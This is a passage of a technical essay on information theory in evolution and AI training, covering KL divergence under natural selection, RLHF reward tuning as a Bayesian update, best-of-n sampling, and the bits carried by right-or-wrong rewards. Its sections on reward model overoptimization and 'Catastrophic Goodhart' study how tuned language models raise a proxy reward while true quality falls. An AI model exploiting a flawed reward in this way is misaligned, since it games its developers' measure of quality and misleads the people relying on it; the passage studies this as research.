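Multiplying benefits instead of adding them does not change MacKay's main result. When the better half survives, only the ranking of genomes matters, and equal benefits produce the same ranking whether they are multiplied or added. The objection is stronger when a change that helps one genome harms another. Such interactions between sites, which geneticists call epistasis, can prevent selection from improving each site separately.

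### Information as the difference selection makes

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik define information without labelling any site as good. Imagine many copies of the same population. In half of them selection acts, and in the other half every individual has the same chance of breeding. Mutation and chance affect all of them. After some generations, the outcomes with selection have one distribution and the outcomes without it have another. The information is:

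D(with selection||without selection)

If selection made no difference, the measure is zero, however much the populations have changed through random drift. The measure also reflects how repeatable evolution is. If selection determines the nucleotide at n sites, every copy of the population ends up with the same nucleotides there, and the information is 2n bits. The remaining sites differ at random from copy to copy and add no information.

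Hledík, Barton and Tkačik compare outcomes at three levels. D(X) compares the state of the whole population, meaning the frequencies of all its genotypes. D(G) compares the genotype of one individual picked at random, and D(Z) compares that individual's phenotype. They are always in this order:

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the divergence of two variables taken together in either of two ways:

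D(X and G) = D(X) + D(G given X) = D(G) + D(X given G)

Once we know the frequencies in a population, picking an individual works the same way with or without selection, so D(G given X) is zero. D(X given G) can't be negative, so D(G) can't exceed D(X). The same argument applies to phenotypes if each genotype produces its phenotypes in the same way with or without selection.

The amount of information can differ greatly between levels. Suppose that without selection, it is equally likely that none, half or all of a population's members carry an allele (one version of a gene), and that selection always keeps the share at half. Then D(X) is log₂3, or 1.58 bits. But a randomly picked individual has an even chance of carrying the allele with or without selection, so D(G) is zero. Further information is lost at the phenotype level when different genotypes produce similar bodies.

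*Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) gives figures for a population of 40 with a mutation rate of 0.005 per site and an allele with a 5% advantage. With one such site, D(X) is 0.8 bits in the long run and D(G) is 0.4 bits. With 100 such sites, D(Z) is 40.7 bits, where Z is the number of beneficial alleles an individual carries. The population then has about 10¹²⁰⁰ possible states, too many to calculate D(X) directly, but by the inequality it is at least 40.7 bits.

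### Why counting sites can mislead

A common shortcut for estimating the information in a genome is to count the sites where mutations lower fitness and allow 2 bits for each. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, by Joel Peck and David Waxman, shows how wrong this method can be when sites interact. At least 7% of the human genome consists of such sites, so the method would give 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

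Their example is a bacterium with 5 million sites and the most extreme epistasis possible, where changing one site alters the effects of changes at all the others. The population starts with a random sequence and evolves until any further single change would be harmful, which takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Counting every site where a change would be harmful, at 2 bits each, gives 10 million bits, although selection has never altered the vast majority of the sequence.

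We estimate that the KL divergence from a random sequence could be at most about 400 bits. We can reconstruct the random starting sequence from the final sequence and a list of the 17 or so changes that led to it. Each change takes about 24 bits to name, because there are 15 million possible single changes. Selection can therefore have removed only about 17 × 24 bits of randomness.

Peck and Waxman propose an alternative they call reproductive information. It is the reduction in uncertainty about an organism's type when someone who already knows the fitness of every type also takes natural selection into account.

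Using the older approach, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, evolved populations of 400 self-copying computer programs that reproduced faster if they could perform certain logical operations. They defined a program's information as the maximum possible entropy of its sequence minus the entropy that remains in a given environment. This difference is the KL divergence from a random sequence. Selection acted strongly on information, weakly on program length, and not at all on a neutral marker.

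Mirmomeni and colleagues conclude that information causes fitness, but they estimated each program's information by testing the fitness of every version with one instruction changed. The link between the two is therefore partly built into the measurement. Like counting sites, the estimate can also mislead when instructions interact.

### How many bits a generation can add

The chain rule also leads to a speed limit. Let X be the state of a population now and Y its state in the next generation. Then:

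D(X) + D(Y given X) = D(Y) + D(X given Y)

The last term can't be negative, so the gain, D(Y) − D(X), is at most D(Y given X), which measures the difference one generation of selection makes to a population whose current state we know.

To calculate it, we can treat each newborn's parent as a random draw from the current population. Without selection, the chance of drawing genotype g is its frequency, x(g). With selection, it is x(g) × w(g), where w(g) is relative fitness. The KL divergence between the two is:

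C = Σ x(g) × w(g) × log₂ w(g)

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik call C the cost of selection. It equals D(new||old) for a single deterministic round of selection, which was 0.232 bits for the bacteria exposed to the antibiotic.

A population of N newborns requires N independent draws, or 2N if selection acts on both parents, and the divergences of independent draws add up. Mutation and recombination then treat the chosen parents in the same way whether or not selection chose them, so they can't increase the divergence. This gives the bound:

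gain in D(X) per generation ≤ k × N × average C

Here k is the number of parents each individual has, 1 or 2. For a population of 100 bacteria, one round with the antibiotic could add at most 23.2 bits. The bound holds for any pattern of mutation and recombination, even if fitness changes over time or depends on which types are common. D(G) can briefly grow faster than the bound allows, but it can never exceed D(X), so the accumulated bound also limits D(G).

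Reproductive capacity still matters because it limits C, which can't exceed the logarithm of the highest relative fitness in the population. If half the population dies and the rest breed equally, C is 1 bit. Kimura's limit for that case was 1 bit per generation, while the new bound is N bits, or 2N with two parents.

The older limits are so much lower because they describe populations in which selection alone determines the frequencies. Hledík confirms that Worden's limit holds in that case if there is no recombination. In a finite population, one variant would eventually replace the others by chance even without selection. Selection only has to change each variant's probability of replacing the others, and it can do so at every birth.

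Worden's measure has another problem in finite populations. It compares the population with an even mixture of all possible genotypes. When chance removes variation, the population moves further from that mixture, so the measured information increases even without selection.

For humans, the new bound is surprisingly high. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik assume an effective population of 10,000, which accounts for people contributing unequally to later generations, and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits per generation. With two parents per person, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, selection could accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's maximum. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

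### The fate of one new allele

Suppose a beneficial allele appears as a single copy in a population of 100 and then either takes over or dies out before any other mutation interferes. Without selection, it would take over with probability 1/100. If selection raises this chance to f, the information gained by the end is:

f × log₂(f / 0.01) + (1 − f) × log₂[(1 − f) / 0.99]

If the allele is certain to take over, the gain is log₂100, or 6.64 bits. If it has a 6% chance of taking over, the gain is only 0.085 bits, because the allele will probably disappear, just as it would have without selection. The table uses the standard approximation for weak selection, except in the last row. The cost C in the table is summed over all the generations until the allele takes over or dies out.

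| Advantage of the allele | Chance of taking over | Information gained, in bits | Total cost of selection, in bits | Bits gained per bit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.0089 | 0.000093 | 95 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 0.037 | 0.00043 | 86 |
| 3.1% | 6.0% | 0.085 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Only carriers breed | 100% | 6.64 | 6.64 | 1 |

With very weak selection, the gain per bit of cost approaches 100 bits, which equals the population size and is the most the bound allows. To make the takeover certain, selection has to let only the allele's single carrier breed. The carrier's relative fitness is then 100, and the cost is 6.64 bits in one generation. The bound would permit a gain of 664 bits, but the gain from one allele's takeover can't exceed 6.64 bits.

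Strong selection is inefficient because much of its effect is on how fast the allele spreads. An allele with a 3% advantage becomes common much faster than it would by chance, so D(X) is high for a while. Once the allele has taken over or died out, the population is the same however fast that happened, so part of the information disappears. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik show that selection can achieve the same chance of success with less selection overall if it weakens once the allele is common and unlikely to die out.

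Many weak effects can therefore require far fewer bits than one strong effect. Seventy-eight independent alleles, each with a 6% chance of taking over, would provide as much information as one allele certain to take over, but would require about 0.09 bits in total instead of 6.64. On average, fewer than five of them would take over.

Experiments with bacteria raise a different problem for Kimura's account. In his theory, a population that is still adapting has lower mean fitness than one that has already adapted, and each bit gained requires a minimum amount of this shortfall. In *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022) found that *E. coli* evolving with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, violated the basic version of this theory.

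McGee and colleagues replace Kimura's cost with regret, a term from learning theory for how far a learner's total score falls short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For a population, the fixed choices are its lineages. Their regret bounds also cover changing environments and fitness that depends on which types are common, and their bacterial data agreed with the bounds. They argue that no other algorithm can consistently outperform selection at this task. A population with low regret has done nearly as well as its best lineage, but that lineage may itself be poorly adapted.

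### Holding information against mutation

So far, an allele's fixation or loss has been permanent. If mutation keeps converting each allele into the other, selection must continue indefinitely to preserve the information gained. Once selection begins in a population that had none, information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per site, and then levels off.

The cost bound on information gains is loose at this stage, since it permits further gains when there are none. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik compare it with an earlier bound based on fitness flux, the rate at which a population adapts. The fitness flux bound falls to zero as adaptation stops, so it is tighter late on, while the cost bound is tighter early on. Neither bound gives the amount of information that a population can hold for a given cost.

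For a single site with two alleles, they calculated this amount directly. Very strong selection keeps almost the whole population on the better allele, which is worth 1 bit. Harmful mutations appear Nμ times per generation, and removing each one costs about 1/(N ln 2) bits. The cost per generation is therefore μ/ln 2, and the information held per bit of cost is:

ln 2 / μ

This agrees with older estimates that selection can maintain only about 1/μ functional sites. In the 1970s, Manfred Eigen used that limit to argue that early organisms, which must have copied their genes inaccurately, could not have had long genomes.

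With weak selection, the better allele has an advantage s that is small compared with 1/N. If mutations are also rare, the allele's average frequency is only about Ns/2 above one half. This is worth N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits and costs about Nμs²/(2 ln 2) bits per generation. The strength of selection cancels when we divide one by the other, leaving N/μ. A more accurate formula that allows for more frequent mutation is:

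N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

With a population of 100 and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, strong selection maintains about 6,900 bits per bit of cost, and weak selection maintains about 960,000. Weak selection has a low cost because the population usually consists entirely of one allele, and the cost is zero when there is no variation. Selection acts only in the occasional periods when both alleles are present, making the better one slightly more likely to replace the other.

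### A thousand weakly selected sites

One weakly selected site holds very little information, but a trait such as height depends on many sites. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each. Every beneficial allele multiplied fitness by 1.01, the mutation rate was 0.0005, and each offspring inherited a random mixture of its two parents' alleles.

The genomes started with about 500 beneficial alleles. In the long run, their number stayed well above what chance alone would produce, and the population held 88 bits of information with only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. That is about 71,000 bits held for each bit of selection per generation, close to the 74,000 that the weak-selection formula predicts. With strong selection at the same mutation rate, holding 88 bits would take about 0.06 bits per generation, about fifty times as much.

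Each site held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to the beneficial allele being present about two thirds of the time. A biologist who sequenced one site could learn very little about what selection favoured and would need to combine evidence from hundreds. Fitnesses in this simulation multiply across sites, so many small effects can combine into a large amount of information even without MacKay's strictly additive fitness.

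The advantage of weak selection depends on the sites not interfering with one another. In a finite population, a good allele may happen to occur in genomes with many bad ones and disappear along with them. In simulations with 10,000 sites, this interference became important once the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation. Populations under extremely strong selection held even less information than those under moderate selection, because so much variation was removed that recombination had little left to shuffle. Without recombination, populations held less information at every cost.

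### Breeding as a way to send a message

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins measures the same limit with a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, catches wild fruit flies and breeds them selectively for many generations to send Bob a message. On an agreed day she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and sequences its genome. The most information she can send is the most that selection can put into a single genome.

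Bob is allowed to catch only one fly. If he could catch many, Alice could encode her message in the proportions of different flies, and no single fly would carry much of it. The bacteria carried most of their information about the antibiotic in the proportions of different bacteria.

In Watkins's model, Alice picks a target sequence of L binary sites and always breeds from the half of her flies that match it best. Watkins calculates the mutual information between her choice of target and Bob's fly, which is highest when she makes every target equally likely. Averaged over all targets, the genomes are then distributed randomly, as they would be without selection, so the mutual information equals the average of D(G) over her targets.

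Alice can specify every site if the genome is short enough for most offspring to escape mutation. The limit is ln 2/μ sites, or 693 bits if the mutation rate μ is 1 in 1,000. With sexual reproduction and a very long genome, selection determines each site only weakly, but the total information can reach about 0.115/μ², or 115,000 bits. Watkins shows that a population somewhat larger than 1/(4μ), which is 250 flies at this mutation rate, is enough to approach this total. His calculation assumes that each offspring draws each site separately from a parent chosen at random from the whole population. In simulations with two parents, the capacity was somewhat lower.

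The capacity is much lower for asexual flies. The offspring of one parent differ from it only by new mutations, so even the best of N offspring is only slightly better than average. Watkins finds that the capacity is on the order of log(N)/μ, however strongly Alice selects. His approximations for long genomes imply a limit of about log₂(N)/μ bits, or 9,000 bits for 500 flies at the same mutation rate. Doubling their number would add only 1,000 bits, and matching the sexual population would take more than 10³⁴ flies.

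The advantage of sex depends on Alice scoring flies so that each matching site helps regardless of the others. If a good result depends on particular combinations of alleles, recombination can break them up. Watkins also says that some parts of a genome must be accurate for an organism to survive, and the limit of about 1/μ still applies to those parts. He suggests that development and gene control might rely on more diffuse information, but he doesn't know whether genomes evolve to store information that way.

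### What limits a real genome

Nobody has proved a general limit on the information that selection can maintain for a given cost. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik don't know whether any form of selection can do better than weak selection with recombination. In typical species, N/μ is far larger than the number of sites in the genome, so something else must set the limit in practice. Candidates include genome length, the tendency of neighbouring sites to be inherited together, and epistasis.

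The results could change the debate about which parts of the human genome are functional. Less than 15% of the genome shows detectable selection. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik expect these regions to hold less than 2 bits per site, because other sequences would often work equally well. The rest of the genome could still hold considerable information in total, spread across sites where selection is too weak to detect. This remains only a possibility because they haven't estimated the information in any real genome.

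Hledík later asked how much information organisms need, using the example of proteins that must attach to the right places in DNA to switch genes on or off. In his models, larger populations maintain more information and achieve higher fitness. Selection also favours gene-control systems that need less information to reach a given fitness. Two species could therefore control their genes equally well with different amounts of information.

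## Choosing the best of several answers: reward tuning as a Bayesian update

A breeder makes high-scoring flies more common, and developers of language models similarly make high-scoring answers more common. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores more often.

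Reward tuning changes the policy, the model's probabilities of choosing each answer. It starts from the reference model, the language model as it was before this tuning.

### Reward minus a penalty

If training only raised the average reward, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They list signs of it in tasks from translation to writing code, where tuned models became less fluent and less varied. Even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, because one answer would usually still score highest.

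Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and maximize:

average reward − β × D(tuned||reference)

Here D is in nats, and β is the amount of reward that justifies moving by one nat. To find the best policy, define a target distribution:

target(x) = reference(x) × exp[ reward(x) / β ] / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

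reward(x) = β ln[ target(x) / reference(x) ] + β ln Z

If we average this over the tuned model's answers and subtract the penalty, the reference probabilities cancel and leave:

β ln Z − β × D(tuned||target)

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The second is never positive and is zero only when the tuned model matches the target, so the target is the optimum.

It also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference probability as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the likelihood and Z as the average likelihood. In selection terms, exp(reward/β) is fitness and reward/β is log fitness. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1.44, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 4. These probabilities and exponentials match the starting frequencies and fitnesses of the three types of bacteria, so the optimum matches the types' frequencies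 after one round with the antibiotic, and its divergence from the reference is 0.232 bits. Halving β squares each likelihood, which has the same effect as a second round with the drug. As β approaches zero, the third answer's probability approaches 1. This distribution collapse corresponds to type C taking over the bacterial population.

It is less clear what counts as evidence in this update. Korbak and colleagues use the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward, which is closer to a convention than to data. The hypotheses are also unusual, because they are the answers themselves. Unlike the coin learner's update, which produced beliefs about the coin, this one produces a distribution over what to write and assigns no probabilities to what people want.

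Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because of the penalty rather than because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward alone leads to collapse, while a method that minimizes a different divergence, and isn't reinforcement learning, obtains comparable results. They also distinguish two ways to fail: choosing a bad target and approximating a good one badly. Training approximates the target by searching for the nearest distribution that the network can represent.

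Developers often stop training well before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal Bayesian result still holds when they stop at a chosen KL divergence, though it treats such results as only suggestive of what happens in practice anyway.

### Keeping the best of n

A simpler way to select answers is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the best. We can calculate its KL divergence from the reference model without knowing anything about the scores.

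Line up the reference model's possible answers from worst to best, and let t be the fraction of its answers that score lower than a given one. If ties never occur and each answer is very improbable, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below t only if all of them do, which has probability tⁿ. Its density at t is therefore n × tⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

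D(best of n||reference) = ln n + (n − 1) × [average of ln t for the best of n]

That average is the integral of n × tⁿ⁻¹ × ln t from 0 to 1, which is −1/n. The result is:

D(best of n||reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 answers, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats (2.65 bits). A breeder who kept only the top sixteenth of a population would move it by 4 bits. Best-of-16 moves the distribution less because the winner comes from the top sixteenth only 64% of the time.

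Best-of-n is also an exact Bayesian update, and here the likelihood is a real probability. It is tⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 other random answers all score lower. Best-of-16 therefore produces the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after learning that an answer beat 15 others. This distribution is also the optimum of the penalized objective when the reward is ln t and β is 1/15.

The formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More draws can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit. With 16 draws, the true divergence is almost exactly 1 bit, while the formula gives 2.65 bits and keeps growing with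 n.

The formula fails there because the draws repeat the same answers. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence, in nats, by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for 16 draws is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can be badly wrong for a multiple-choice question.

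### What the 2.65 bits are about

Best-of-16 doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself gains no information. If we stop filtering, it answers exactly as before, just as the gamblers kept making the same bets while their shares of the pool changed. The 2.65 bits describe the model and filter together.

The number also doesn't depend on what the score measures. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. This table shows how far three ways of scoring raise the average quality, in standard deviations:

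| Answers drawn | KL divergence in bits | Perfect score | Score half noise | Alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.22 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8.53 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0 |

"Half noise" means that half of the score's variance is independent noise, and the last column assumes that alphabetical position is unrelated to quality. Each row has the same divergence in all three cases. Two objectives that rank the answers identically would also select the same answers and have the same divergence.

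Training changes the weights, so a tuned model can retain some of the reward model's effect after the reward model is gone. But KL divergence still doesn't measure whether the answers improved. If a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", training it to always write "Sure" adds 1 bit of KL divergence without making any answer better.

### When the true score turns down

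When the noise in the score is independent and normally distributed, more selection always helps, though less than the score suggests. Real reward models behave worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, which used models of the GPT-3 generation.

Measuring true human preferences at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nearly all of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

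The proxy score rose, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. They call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fit the gold score, measured from the reference model's average:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and also depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the entire gain is lost at four times the divergence where it peaks, and for reinforcement learning this happens at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

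Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher score and so gained less from tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Yet reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in gold score, so ranking the methods by KL divergence would be misleading. Gao and colleagues warn against doing so because a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

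In their experiments, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it did no more than stopping early would. This casts doubt on the idea that the penalty keeps a model faithful to the true objective, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Because the gold model stands in for people, the experiment also can't detect errors that arise if labellers prefer answers that merely look right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that tune a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

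### High scores at almost no divergence

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar answers. A proxy might learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length even when answers are already too long. A KL penalty is meant to keep the model producing answers that the proxy can score reliably. Whether a small divergence guarantees this depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

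In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, from heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common. They prove that if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference model as small as we like.

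For example, suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t² when t is large. It then writes an answer scoring above 10,000 once in 100 million tries. If a tuned model does so once in a thousand tries and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is at least 10 points or so higher, yet its divergence from the reference model is only 0.015 bits. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 tries, the gain is still at least 10 points or so, and the divergence drops to 0.0002 bits. By contrast, raising the average of a normally distributed score by 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50 nats, or 72 bits.

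If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can improve it only slightly, so nearly all of the gain in score comes from error in the score. KL divergence weights a rare event by its probability, so it can be negligible even when a rare change in behaviour has an enormous effect on the score.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but it can distort objectives in which very large gains matter. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best answer from a deliberate search for high-scoring text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the reward by only roughly 0.02.

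Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. So if the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models were also light-tailed, the fall they measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. Keeping only answers that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74, but raising the cutoff to 4 reduces it to 0.32, because most of the top scorers are then middling answers with large positive noise. As the cutoff rises further, average quality eventually climbs back toward 1, the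 top of the middling range, without passing it, although the paper states that it falls to zero.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people have made M comparisons and the tuned model has moved K nats from the reference model, its average true reward can rise by at most:

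σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) )

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K is the same one that required 50 nats for a gain of 10 standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, so the limit on its gain is 1.92 standard deviations, and with a perfect score it achieves 1.77. The limit also accounts for the square-root relation between reward and divergence that Korbak and colleagues could not explain.

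The number of comparisons, M, limits the useful divergence because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data give no reason to prefer any other answer, so the gain can't exceed that from choosing the best relevant answer among those compared. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Each tenfold increase in data raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

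Once K exceeds the limit set by the data, further divergence can't reflect any more information about people's preferences, because the comparisons contain no more. In this model, the extra divergence doesn't help, but it does no harm as long as the reward model makes the best possible estimate from its data. True reward can fall only if the reward model's estimate is worse than that.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than its square root. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels,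 the square root fit better. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted sampled answers by exp(reward/β), the Bayesian form of tuning. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or on models whose weights have been changed by training.

### Divergence and forgetting

KL divergence may be a better guide to what tuning damages. Models often lose old skills while learning a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using dozens of training settings, and tested it on unrelated tasks. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills, even without a KL penalty.

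To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, divergence on the new task explained 71%. These figures are for D(reference||tuned), the reverse of the direction used in the penalty. In the small network, D(tuned||reference) explained 93%.

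Their explanation uses Bayes' rule again. When answers are either right or wrong, keeping the right ones and discarding the rest gives the always-correct distribution closest to the reference model, as measured by D(new||reference). Suppose a model solves a problem one time in eight, and its correct solutions are split equally among eight methods. Keeping every correct solution moves the model by 3 bits. Training it on examples to always use one of those methods moves it by 6 bits, with no further gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends toward the smaller move. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this under simplifying assumptions. They also tested the explanation by training the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing behaviour, and this supervised version forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

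The relation looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. Between two kinds of supervised training, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know the mechanism by which divergence on one task damages performance on another, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

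Developers can also limit divergence without a penalty. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning tasks through LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that leave the original weights fixed. Omitting the penalty did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Adapters with a higher rank, which can change the model in more ways, moved it further from the reference. The runs were short, and the researchers describe the results as exploratory.

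## Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems: bits supplied and bits stored

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can train a language model on such problems without a reward model. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for the same problem.

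The reward is so simple that we can calculate the most information training could supply. Researchers have also limited training to a few parameters, which caps how much information the model could have stored.

### The most that a right-or-wrong reward can carry

A reward carries information only if it was uncertain beforehand. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate, the average information in one reward is the entropy:

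p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂[ 1/(1 − p) ]

Grading an answer right or wrong supplies an average of 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, and less at higher or lower rates. At 1%, a right answer carries 6.64 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 are wrong and carry 0.0145 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

A model learns to predict text by a different method, next-token training, which shows it the correct continuation at every point. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If the model gave that continuation a probability of p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. Here is how the two compare when the answer is a single token:

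| Probability of the right answer | Average bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.469 | 3.32 |
| 1/100 | 0.081 | 6.64 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.011 | 9.97 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens starts roughly at the last row. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model trained from scratch on rewards would spend most of its time in the lower rows, learning almost nothing.

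If the model's probabilities are accurate, seeing the right answer gives at least as much information on average as seeing the reward, because anyone who sees the answer also knows whether the model's guess was right. Rewards can look more informative at pass rates above 50%, where log₂(1/p) is smaller than the reward's entropy, but this compares the surprise of one outcome with an average over outcomes.

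GRPO makes easy and hard problems even less useful. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With four attempts and a pass rate of 1%, this happens 96% of the time.

### Why the model's own words add nothing

An attempt can run to thousands of tokens, so training might seem to supply far more than one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and colleagues at an AI company, shows why the extra text doesn't count. Let R be the rule that decides which answers are right. After each attempt, training changes the model's weights by:

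update = S × advantage

where S is the direction of change that would make the attempt more probable. Given the current weights and everything that happened earlier in training:

I(update; R) ≤ I(S and advantage; R) = I(advantage; R given S) ≤ H(advantage)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The first step is the data-processing inequality. The update is calculated from S and the advantage, and no calculation can add information about R that its inputs lacked. The second step holds because the model wrote its attempt before the program checked it. S would therefore have been the same under any rule, and on its own it carries no information about R. The third step holds because learning R can't remove more uncertainty about the advantage than there was to begin with.

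A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt, so after N attempts the weights can contain at most N more bits about the rule than they did at the start. If the model never succeeds, every reward is zero and it learns nothing.

The attempts also contain a lot of randomness, and training can store some of it. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem by eight equally good methods. Training might settle on one of them by chance, which would add 3 bits to the KL divergence from the reference model. Those bits would reflect which methods the model happened to try, because the reward is the same for all eight.

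Thinking Machines limits the claim to training with one reward at the end of each attempt. An agent that also learned to predict its surroundings could gain more information from each attempt.

### Bits per token

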